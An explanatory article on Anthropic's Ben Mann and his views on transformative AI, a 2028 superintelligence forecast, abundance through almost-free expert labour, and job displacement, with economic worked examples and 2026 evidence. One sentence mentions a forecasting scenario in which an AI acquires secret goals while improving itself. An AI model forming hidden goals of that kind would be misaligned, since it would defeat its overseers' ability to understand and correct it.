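# Ben Mann on AI abundance and why its benefits justify building despite the risk

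## Who Ben Mann is and what he means by transformative AI

Ben Mann, who has worked at the AI company Anthropic since its founding, expects that AI far more capable than people will make expert labour almost free if developers can get it to do what people intend. He puts the chance of human extinction or another extremely bad outcome from AI at between 0 and 10%. He thinks Anthropic should keep building AI despite this risk, while putting a great deal of work into safety.

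### Career

Mann explained this position, and how he came to it, in a July 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, a show about making technology products. Thompson's *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025) gives a transcript. Mann grew up on science fiction, much of it about galaxy-spanning civilisations with sentient robots, so thinking machines never seemed far-fetched to him. Around 2016 he read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it would be very hard to give a powerful AI system human values. Mann says the book made the problem real to him, and that he immediately decided to join OpenAI, then a small research laboratory. He also spent a couple of months at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how advanced AI could go wrong.

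By 2025 Mann was much more hopeful than he had been after reading Bostrom. He said language models had turned out to grasp human values fairly well, which lowered his estimate of how hard it would be to solve alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what people intend. He still called the problem unsolved.

At OpenAI, Mann helped build GPT-3, the 2020 language model that showed how much such systems improve with size. He was among the first authors of its paper, gave demonstrations that helped OpenAI raise a billion dollars from Microsoft, and moved the model onto Microsoft's cloud service. Around the end of 2020 he left with the group that started Anthropic. As Mann tells it, OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of a safety tribe, a research tribe and a startup tribe that had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this was the wrong way to run a company whose mission was to make the arrival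 of very capable AI safe, and he and his colleagues felt that safety wasn't the top priority when it counted. OpenAI might well describe the split differently.

Mann estimates that he has held about fifteen roles at Anthropic. He no longer does AI research. He started the company's product team, and he argues that product work is part of the safety effort because sales pay for safety research and a widely used model gives Anthropic some influence over policy. Around 2024 he set up Labs, a team that turns research into products. Anthropic says this approach produced Claude Code, its programming agent, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In January 2026 it announced that Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, would join Mann at Labs.

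Mann says the rule at Labs is to build for the models of six months or a year ahead, because he expects things that work 20% of the time today to work every time soon. So he also relies on his belief in fast progress when deciding what to build. This approach succeeded with Claude Code, which became a billion-dollar product within six months, according to Anthropic.

Whether Mann counts as a founder of Anthropic is unsettled. The company filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that a footnote in the prospectus describes Mann as "often referred to as a co-founder" but leaves him out of the Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of shareholder votes. Seven others decide how to vote that share: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared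 Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

A spokesperson said that Mann's role had not changed and that it was still fair to call him a co-founder. Anthropic had called him one itself twelve days before the filing, when it opened its Singapore office. But Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders at an event in 2024, and The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), published in late November, also counts seven. Mann speaks as a senior insider with long experience of the company, but he has no say over its controlling vote, and his forecasts are not Anthropic's policy.

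### The interviews

Mann made most of his public statements on these questions within six weeks. On 12 June 2025 he appeared on No Priors, a technology podcast hosted by Sarah Guo and Elad Gil. The notes for the episode, *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025), list economic Turing tests, Anthropic's safety policies and the chance of superintelligence by 2028 among its topics. On 20 July he appeared on Lenny's Podcast, where he discussed jobs, abundance and the risk of catastrophe in more depth.

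In 2026 he has talked mainly about Labs. He told Business Insider that he expects 70 to 80% of the team's projects to fail, and that they do. *70%项目注定被砍？*, 李佳's Chinese account of that interview from September, adds that he hopes to apply the Labs method to biology and clean energy storage, and that he finds speeding up the hard sciences extremely exciting. Dina notes that he also signed an open letter from AI insiders to the US government in July. He appears to have said nothing new in public about almost-free labour since July 2025.

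Mann's exact words in that interview need some care, because Thompson's transcript comes from speech-recognition software, was formatted by a language model, and contains small errors. It drops the word "actually" from a line, also quoted in Refound's *Benjamin Mann*, in which Mann says that progress has "actually" been accelerating. That omission is harmless, but the transcript also has Mann saying that "Claude" came out of the Labs team, where he must mean Claude Code.

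The transcript's speaker labels are also unreliable. At one point the host reads Mann's own writing back to him, in which Mann says that powerful AI may be the last invention humanity needs to make and that, if it goes well, "the sooner it goes well, the better". The transcript then credits Mann with calling this a beautiful summary, but the host almost certainly said it.

### Transformative AI and the economic Turing test

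Mann tends to avoid the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do whatever people can do, because he finds it loaded. He prefers "transformative AI", which puts the focus on whether AI is visibly changing society and the economy rather than on whether it can do everything.

To measure this, he uses the economic Turing test, which he says others devised. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The economic version replaces the conversation with a job. An employer takes on an agent under contract for one to three months, then decides whether to hire it. If the employer says yes and the agent turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. This is much harder to bluff through than a chat, because the agent has to learn the employer's habits, recover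 from its own mistakes and remain useful throughout the contract.

A pass covers only one job, so Mann proposes a basket of jobs to represent the economy, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. AI's score is the share of the basket's total wages that comes from jobs for which it passes. Mann would call AI transformative at a score of about 50%, though he says the exact threshold matters little.

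A basket of three jobs, with invented figures, shows what the weighting does:

| Job | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | Share of workers | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 300 | $40,000 | $12 million | 60% | 30% |
| Software development | 100 | $180,000 | $18 million | 20% | 45% |
| Nursing | 100 | $100,000 | $10 million | 20% | 25% |

Suppose AI passes only for customer service. It can then do the work of most of the people in the basket, but it scores only 30% because their pay is low. If it also passes for software development, the score rises to 75%, which is past Mann's line, even though it hasn't passed for nursing. The measure therefore tracks total pay more closely than the number of people whose work is at stake, and many low-paid workers could face competition from machines well before the score reaches 50%.

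Mann leaves some details open, including which year's wages to use, and that choice can determine whether AI passes the threshold. Suppose competition from AI cuts the wage bills for customer service and software development by three quarters, to $3 million and $4.5 million. At the new wages, the two jobs make up only 43% of the basket, so AI drops back below the threshold without losing any ability. Keeping the weights at their level before AI arrived avoids this absurd result, and is probably what Mann has in mind when he compares his basket to the one for inflation.

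An employer could hire a remote programmer without learning that it is a machine, but would recognize a robot nurse as one. For physical work, the test can therefore only be whether the employer would keep the machine on knowing what it is. Mann does not treat such work as out of reach for AI. He points to humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree, which cost about $20,000 each, and says that what they lack is intelligence. Without capable robots, though, AI can reach 50% only if computer-based jobs account for at least half of all wages.

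The definition also differs from the test, because transformative AI is supposed to be changing the economy, whereas the economic Turing test measures what employers would do if offered the machine. Mann is aware of this. He says institutions are "sticky" and slow to change, and he treats the threshold as the start of a new era, with large effects on output and employment to follow.

His second sign, which comes closer to measuring the effects themselves, is growth in world output of more than 10% a year, compared with about 3% when he spoke. At 3% the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 10% in a little over seven. In the same remarks, Mann imagines goods and services doubling every year, which would take growth of 100%, far above his own threshold.

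### The 2028 forecast

Mann gives roughly even odds of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, by about 2028. He takes the date from other people's forecasts. When asked how much time was left, he said he mostly deferred to the "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, and according to the transcript he then named Metaculus, a forecasting website, as the best source.

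This is very likely a mishearing. Mann then says the forecasters had moved their date to 2028 but kept the old name because they had already bought the web address. That remark fits AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, but makes no sense for Metaculus. Later the transcript mentions a "Metaculus story" about an AI that acquires secret goals while it improves itself, but Metaculus is a forecasting website and has no such story. The notes to the No Priors episode, from a month earlier, link to AI 2027's site.

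So the date comes from one group's model, which Mann found persuasive, and should not count as a second, independent estimate. The topics of AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Eli Lifland about AI 2027, suggest which estimates such a forecast needs, and an error in any of them would change the date. These estimates include how quickly AI comes to handle longer tasks, how fast effective computing power grows, and how long it takes to get from superhuman programmers to superintelligence.

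Publicity for the interview made the forecast sound firmer than it was. In the clip that opens the episode, Mann seems to give 2028 as his own date for even odds. In the full passage, 2028 is the forecasters' date, and his own phrase is "a small handful of years", which he calls "probably reasonable". The episode's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, goes further, describing AGI as "likely coming by 2027-2028". It also says Mann believes 20% unemployment is inevitable, although in the conversation the host brought up that figure, as a prediction by Dario Amodei.

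Mann's main reason for finding the date plausible is scaling laws, the regularities by which language models improve as developers add computing power and data. He is struck that they have held over so many orders of magnitude. He concedes that keeping them going took a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. He compares this to the chip industry, which stopped counting transistors per chip and began counting computing power per data centre. He says one has to "change the definition around a little bit". This weakens his argument somewhat, because a trend that continues only under a changed measure is poorer evidence about the future than one that continues under the original measure.

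He also cites a tenfold fall in the cost of a given level of AI ability and says that, if it continues, models in three years would be a thousand times smarter for the same price. If the fall is yearly, today's ability would be a thousand times cheaper in three years, but the cost figures do not show how much smarter a model the same money would buy. Mann expects progress to hit a wall at some point, though he does not say when.

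Mann's forecast is clearer about the date than about what would count as it coming true. When the host asked how anyone would recognise superintelligence, Mann again cited the economic Turing test and growth above 10%, the same signs he uses for transformative AI. But a machine that employers would keep on in half of all jobs, weighted by wages, might be no better than a competent employee, while superintelligence would outdo the best experts. Mann also expects the effects of superintelligence to take time to spread and to reach some parts of the world well before others. So, by his account, superintelligence could exist in laboratories in 2028 while world growth is still close to 3%.

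## Abundance as almost-free expert labour and faster science

Mann hopes that superintelligence will eventually bring what he calls abundance, a world "where labor is almost free" and where people who want something done can ask an AI expert to do it. He described this world in July 2025, in the interview transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, when he was asked about unemployment. He placed it about 20 years ahead, though he gives roughly even odds that superintelligence will arrive by 2028.

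### From superintelligence to plenty

Mann claims that if developers build superintelligence and succeed in aligning it, the world will have an enormous supply of expert minds whose labour costs almost nothing. These minds would speed up science, technology, education and mathematics, making goods and services plentiful. Mann doesn't explain why the labour would be so cheap. He presumably means that a company can copy a trained model at will, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and educate.

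The abundance Mann describes depends on first achieving safe superintelligence. He says the world will have it "if we do our jobs right", and he regards alignment as an unsolved problem. He is therefore describing what success would look like, and he thinks that outcome depends on how developers behave.

He also admits that he can't see very far ahead. He uses "singularity" for the point beyond which change is too fast for anyone to forecast easily, and he expects abundance to come after it. He says of the difficulties people will face then that "hopefully we'll have figured it out". This uncertainty weakens his prediction of abundance, because someone who can't forecast life after the singularity can't be confident that it will be abundant. The earlier steps are easier to test, since anyone can check whether expert work is getting cheaper and whether science is speeding up.

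Mann's evidence on price is the tenfold fall in the cost of a given level of AI ability. If the cost falls that much every year, an analysis that takes $1,000 of computing today will take $1 in three years. But the saving applies only to work that today's models can already do. The best model of 2028 may be expensive to run, so the newest kinds of expertise would become cheap only some years after they first appeared.

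When the host asked what was holding back progress in AI, Mann named chips, data centres and electricity. He guessed that ten times as many chips would speed up progress considerably, though less than tenfold. AI experts would also need chips to run, so their labour can't become cheaper than the hardware and power it uses.

### What Amodei adds

Mann borrows the phrase "a country of geniuses" from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei means millions of copies of one AI model. Each is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for weeks, and takes in information and acts 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

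By a rough calculation, a million copies at those speeds would do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people. Even 100 million would be only one expert for every 80 people on Earth. More copies would improve the ratio, as would running them around the clock. Still, a workforce that could transform research might be much too small to let eight billion people hand over whatever they want done. Mann's abundance needs either far more computing power than Amodei's country of geniuses would use or far more efficient models.

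Amodei is more specific than Mann about science and explains why he expects AI to speed it up. He estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or money. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent is holding biology back, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

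The CRISPR example is suggestive, but it relies on hindsight. That neglected observation proved worth pursuing, but it is hard to count the equally promising ones that led nowhere. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess.

From it he draws a list of things that could happen within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI:

- Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases.
- Cancer deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more.
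- Medicine prevents Alzheimer's disease and cures most mental illness.
- The human lifespan doubles to about 150 years.

Amodei says the list has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. None of the advances is due yet, because he counts from the arrival of powerful AI, which in 2024 he thought could happen as early as 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in a January 2026 essay that it could be as little as one to two years away. On that schedule, these advances would come in about 2032 at the earliest.

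Amodei also explains what would keep progress from going faster. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow the use of inventions that already work, and physics sets limits that intelligence cannot remove. For these reasons he rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within days. Mann, who uses the word freely, allows two decades for the change, so the two men may disagree less about speed than their language suggests.

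Mann and Amodei differ more clearly over economics. Amodei is less confident that AI can produce economic growth than that it can invent new technology, because an economy depends so much on what people and institutions will accept. Mann's claim about abundance is mainly economic, so Amodei's support is weakest for the main part of it.

Amodei's boldest economic figure is 20% annual growth in the developing world, which he calls a "dream scenario" rather than what will happen by default. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000 a year, to China's current level (around $13,000) in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take the full decade, and longer once the region's population growth is taken into account.

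### What stays scarce

How much free expert labour would lower a product's cost depends on how much of that cost is expert labour. For a piece of software it may be nearly all of it, so the software would become almost free. For a house, design and paperwork might account for a tenth, with the rest going on land, materials and work on the site, so the house would be only 10% cheaper.

Amodei makes the same point with the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. Economists would say planes and pilots have a low elasticity of substitution, meaning one can't easily replace the other. How much cheap expertise can benefit the whole economy depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between expertise and other inputs.

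Suppose that expert labour accounts for 30% of the cost of everything the world produces, and that AI multiplies the supply of that labour by E while every other input stays the same. Output becomes E^0.3 times its present level if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and 1 / (0.3/E + 0.7) times if it is 0.5. The 30% share is invented, but the contrast between the two cases would be similar for other shares.

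| Expert labour compared with today | Output if inputs substitute fairly well (elasticity 1) | Output if they substitute poorly (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 1.37 times |
| 100 times | 4.0 times | 1.42 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.43 times |

Mann would take growth above 10% a year as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. A decade of 10% growth would leave the world economy about 1.9 times as large as a decade of 3% growth. Ten times as much expert labour would be enough to produce that difference in the first case, but no amount would be enough in the second, because land, energy, machines and manual work limit output to a one-off gain of 43%.

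The first case also connects two of Mann's numbers, though he doesn't connect them himself. If the price of expert labour fell tenfold every year, the same budget would buy ten times as much of it each year, and output would double annually, which is the pace he imagined in the interview. After ten years the economy would be about a thousand times larger, which is very hard to believe while the supply of land and energy stays fixed.

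But these inputs need not stay fixed, because AI could help engineers design better power stations, chips and robots. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round most obstacles in time, so the dispute is largely about how fast AI can expand the supply of everything else. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the expansion to be slow. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3 to 5% a year instead of the 20 to 30% that some optimists expect, partly because the physical world is hard to change quickly. The top of Clark's range is half of Mann's threshold, so someone at Anthropic can believe in powerful AI without expecting explosive growth.

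Medicine is a good test because time is scarce there as well as money. A drug might take five years to discover and seven to test in people. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take seven years, only 1.7 times as fast as before. For the whole process to be ten times as fast, testing would also have to shrink to little more than a year.

Amodei thinks this is possible. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Very effective treatments get through sooner, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 did when regulators approved them in nine months. This argument is reasonable for treatments with quick and obvious effects, but weaker for prevention. COVID was spreading so fast that trials soon showed a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, whereas a trial of a drug meant to prevent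 Alzheimer's in healthy 50-year-olds might take many years to show a benefit. Amodei similarly concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it. He hopes that reliable biological markers of ageing will allow shorter trials.

Long trials would delay the first cures, but they wouldn't necessarily limit how many eventually arrive, because hospitals can run many trials at once if they have enough patients, staff and money. So medicine could still end up advancing much faster, as Amodei predicts, even if he is wrong about the date.

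Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also use clinical trials as an example. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. They accuse many AI chief executives of ignoring such bottlenecks, and cite the prediction of a century's progress in a few years, linking to Amodei's essay. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who discusses bottlenecks at length. He differs from them mainly on how quickly those bottlenecks can be overcome.

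Kapoor and his co-authors don't treat the obstacles as permanent. They ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs by computer simulation, and how to redesign the agencies that approve drugs. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI, which complicate Mann's argument because a ban can keep expert help from people even when AI could provide it for pennies. In an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes endanger lives, the use of AI trails decades behind its invention. If they are right, Mann's 20 years could pass before abundance reaches hospitals.

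Mann's partial reply is that the effects will spread slowly and unevenly. He quotes the line that the future is already here but unevenly distributed, crediting it to Arthur C. Clarke, though it is usually attributed to the novelist William Gibson. This answers the objection that institutions are slow, but not the objection that some things will remain scarce after institutions have adapted. Mann did not discuss land, energy prices or drug trials in the interview.

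### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has come closest to the world Mann describes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported in early December that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. In November, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, while working with the company's internal Claude models.

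In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a company statement that puts the computing needed to find solutions to the ten problems at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. The figure covers only the problems the model solved, and it excludes the cost of training the model and the time people spent preparing the papers. Even so, $200 is so little for work that had defeated specialists that "almost free" is already a fair description of some expert labour in this field.

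But mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or permits, and a computer can check it. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research on AI itself, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Much of the science Mann hopes to speed up, including biology and clean energy, is open-ended or depends on slow experiments.

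The new theorems haven't made anyone richer yet either, as far as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson can tell. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 papers of AI mathematics released by OpenAI, and he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He thinks it foolish to dwell on this, because mathematics has always taken time to help the rest of science. He has no doubt that some of the ideas in the 372 papers would prove useful if the relevant mathematicians understood them all. His answer is convincing about mathematics in general, but it also implies a new bottleneck, because people can absorb only so many papers unless they leave the understanding to AI as well.

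Good questions may also run short. In September the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warned that AI was using up the supply of fruitful open problems faster than the field could replace it. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and yet progress stalls. Litt, also a mathematician, stresses that this is a story, not a prediction. Both concerns suggest that Mann's assumption that more expert labour will bring faster progress might fail even in the field where that labour is cheapest.

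### World growth in 2026

The world economy shows no sign of abundance so far. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that growth would fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027, as 耿 and 刘 (2026) reported in *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*. Growth is therefore about the same as when Mann gave his interview.

War accounts for part of this. The IMF estimates that disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz could take 0.9 percentage points off growth in 2026. Adding all of that back gives 4.0%, still far short of 10%. The disruption also shows that energy supply can hold back an economy however advanced its machines are. The IMF expects oil to cost about 41% more on average than in 2025, and several Gulf producers' economies to shrink by more than a tenth.

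AI affects the forecast mostly through investment spending. The IMF credits an AI investment boom with offsetting some of the damage from the war, and the countries doing best include those with close ties to the makers of AI hardware. Building data centres raises output in the year of construction whether or not they ever make expert labour cheap, so this growth is weak evidence for Mann's chain.

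Growth figures could also understate any abundance. Statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it. If legal advice became nearly free and people used ten times as much of it, they might still spend less on it than before, and its weight would shrink. A family could be much better off with a free lawyer, doctor and tutor while measured output barely rose. Mann's 10% threshold is a good test for an abundance of houses, energy and manufactured goods, but it could miss much of the free expertise at the centre of his vision.

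## Jobs and incomes on the way to abundance

Mann expects a "scary transition period" before abundance arrives. He said in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* that people who use AI will at first get far more done, and that growing companies will keep hiring. He expects AI to then displace many people in lower-skilled jobs and in jobs where there is little room to do the work better. He finds it hard to imagine that capitalism in about 20 years will look anything like it does today.

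He gave no figure or start date for the job losses. When the host quoted Amodei's forecasts that unemployment could reach 20% and that AI could take half of white-collar jobs, Mann did not accept or reject either number.

Mann distinguished between people who lack the skills for available jobs and people whose jobs have vanished, and he expects a combination of the two. These problems need different remedies. A bookkeeper can retrain as a nurse if hospitals need nurses, but retraining achieves little if machines come to do the nursing too. As AI takes on more kinds of work, the main problem should shift from a lack of skills towards a lack of jobs.

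He expects to lose his own job as well. "At some point, it's coming for all of us," he told the host. He has stopped planning his elder daughter's education around a career. Ten or twenty years ago he might have prepared her for a top school, but he now doubts that any of that will matter.

Anthropic was nevertheless hiring as fast as it could. When a new employee asked why the company wanted people it expected to replace, the answer was that the next couple of years were critical and AI could not yet replace anyone completely. Mann thinks most people have noticed little because exponential growth looks flat at the start. That may be right, but people would also notice little if no upheaval were coming.

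### Two examples from 2025

Mann cited customer service and programming as evidence that work was already changing. He said that Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, resolved 82% of customer queries without human help. The amount of work left for staff probably fell by less than 82%, because the queries that still need a person tend to be the hard ones. Suppose that 18 of every hundred queries are hard and take three minutes each, while the other 82 take one minute each. If Fin handles the 82 easy ones, staff time falls from 136 minutes to 54, a cut of about 60%. To keep all its staff busy, the company would then need about two and a half times as much difficult work.

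Mann thinks some of that work exists, because companies used to drop tricky cases for lack of time. But a company has only so many customers with problems, so the backlog will run out. Customer service may therefore be among the jobs with little room for improvement, which Mann worries about.

Mann said Claude was writing about 95% of the code, though he did not say on which team. He preferred to say that people were producing 10 or 20 times as much code. The two descriptions agree if programmers still write as much by hand as before, since a twentyfold increase in the total would then make Claude's share 95%. But its share would also be 95% if the total had stayed the same and programmers wrote a twentieth of what they used to. Neither description measures how useful the extra code is, or how long people spend deciding what to build and checking the result.

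If each programmer becomes ten times as productive, companies will employ the same number of programmers only if they want ten times as much software. Mann is hopeful about this, and says he has never heard a hiring manager at a growth company say they didn't want more people. But managers at growing companies are the most likely to want more staff, so this is poor evidence about employers in general.

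### AI on paid projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI agents can complete paid freelance work from start to finish. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three trained reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

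When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists Anthropic's figures from November, with Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 20.8% in the same comparison. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

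Part of the rise may come from more generous test conditions. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend up to $150, and a second agent criticised its drafts until they were good enough or the money ran out. The larger budget also matters for Mann's claim about price, because an agent that spends $150 costs three quarters as much as a freelancer on the median project, which is far from free. But many projects presumably cost less than the limit, and Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 for the same amount of text.

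Like the economic Turing test, the index measures whether someone who pays for work would be satisfied with a machine's. But it leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, physical labour or results that take a long time to judge, and an employee on a three-month contract would face at least one of these. It also counts a small project as much as a large one, whereas Mann would weight jobs by pay. So a score of 41.3% doesn't mean AI is close to Mann's threshold of 50%.

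Workers also can't tell much from the results about whose job is safe. In the July tests, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They finished hours' worth of coding or digital art in minutes, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November, those two among them, met its standard for an employee.

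Eleven tasks at one research group are a narrow sample, but the result helps explain how models can improve so quickly without replacing many people. If a model does two thirds of a task well, somebody still has to find and fix the faulty third, which can take up much of the time saved.

### Employment so far

US employment figures show only a small difference between jobs that AI can do and other jobs. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, a mid-2026 interview with the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, mentions two sets of figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in May that employment had fallen by 0.2% in 18 occupations exposed to AI and risen by 0.8% in all others. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in the most exposed sectors had fallen by about 1% since late 2022. Workers under 25 fared worst, mainly because employers created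 fewer entry-level jobs.

Comparing exposed occupations with the others rules out causes that affect all jobs equally, but not causes that hit the exposed ones harder. Edwards suggests that rising interest rates are one such cause, because many technology companies depend on investors' money and the prospect of higher rates makes them wary of hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in spring 2022, and the labour market peaked about three months later. When jobs are scarce, employers can demand more experience, which hurts young workers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any comparison that starts in late 2022 captures both its effects and those of the slowdown. Edwards believes AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others, but doubts that anyone will ever measure the balance reliably.

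Some evidence also supports Mann's prediction that people will at first do more work with AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and more hours. But we learn little from this about freelancers who have lost clients to a chatbot, because the AI-related projects don't include the jobs those clients no longer advertise.

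### Wages and cheap goods

Mann's argument doesn't explain where people's incomes would come from. Almost-free labour makes goods cheaper, but most people buy goods with wages they earn by selling their own labour. Once a machine can do a job for $1 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person $30 for it. Some people might keep their jobs at very low pay, so much of the damage could fail to show up in the unemployment rate.

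A household that earns $50,000 might spend $20,000 on services made up mostly of expert labour and $30,000 on housing, food, energy and other things. If AI makes the services 90% cheaper and other prices stay the same, the same purchases cost $32,000. The household is then better off even if its pay falls to $40,000, but worse off if it falls to $25,000. With no income, it can't afford even the cheaper services.

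Some of the money that employers save on wages reaches customers through lower prices, and the rest goes to the owners of AI models, chips, power stations and land. Edwards says workers' share of US income is already about as low as it was in 1929. Abundance could therefore make the world much richer on average while leaving people who own little worse off, unless governments redistribute income or ownership spreads.

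Mann comes close to acknowledging this when he says that capitalism may become unrecognisable, since an economy in which few people earn wages needs another way to share out what it produces. But he did not suggest one when the host asked him about jobs. He said that society needs to "get ahead of" the displacement, but his practical advice was for individuals to give AI ambitious tasks and, when it fails, to start afresh and try several more times. This may help some workers outdo others, but it won't help them once employers no longer need workers.

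In October 2025 Anthropic published more specific policy ideas for discussion, including training grants, taxes on AI use and national wealth funds that would own stakes in AI. Training grants help people who lack skills. A wealth fund could also help people whose jobs have vanished, because it would pay them a share of the income from AI.

### The messy middle

People may need that help long before goods become plentiful. Molly Kinder, who spent three years studying AI and work at the Brookings Institution, calls the period between today's labour market and any future abundance the "messy middle". In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she says it could last for decades. Most jobs would survive, but AI would eliminate many in law, finance, consulting and other office work, because it is best at tasks people do entirely on a computer.

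Mann expects lower-skilled workers to be especially vulnerable, while Kinder thinks some of the best-paid workers will be too. Both consider clerical workers vulnerable. Where they differ, the Remote Labor Index supports Kinder, since it shows rapid progress on skilled computer work. Robots have not yet made comparable progress on the work done in restaurants, building sites and hospitals.

Kinder compares the messy middle to the loss of US manufacturing jobs between the 1980s and the 2000s, when the economy as a whole did well but the industrial heartland did not. She also describes a semiconductor engineer in his sixties who used to earn about $200,000 and now makes $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. He did not lose his job to AI, but his case shows that someone with a specialised skill may never find another job at similar pay, even while most people are in work.

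Many people in Silicon Valley propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Kinder argues that this would fail during the transition to abundance, when society would still depend on workers such as builders, hospital staff and police officers. If everyone received enough to replace a software engineer's salary, people earning $40,000 to $60,000 in those jobs would have little reason to work. This is a good objection to very large payments, but a modest basic income would leave most of these workers with a reason to keep working.

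Kinder prefers wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when an older worker takes a lower-paid job. If it covered half the difference, the engineer would receive about $82,500 a year on top of the roughly $35,000 he earns from driving. Hospital workers might resent paying taxes for that, so the scheme would probably need a cap. With a cap, the engineer would still lose most of his former income. Kinder also wants companies in sectors that cut jobs for young people to pay into a fund, and to get the money back only if they offer apprenticeships. If machines eventually did all the work, she says, people would need some kind of full income replacement.

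### The case against permanent unemployment

Edwards agrees that AI will let companies manage with fewer employees, perhaps 20 where they once needed 200, but she thinks it is close to absurd to conclude that tens of millions of people will never work again. Most people who lose a job find another, and the average spell of US unemployment lasts less than three months. Shoe factories employ far fewer people than they did in 1905, but this did not create a class of shoemakers permanently out of work.

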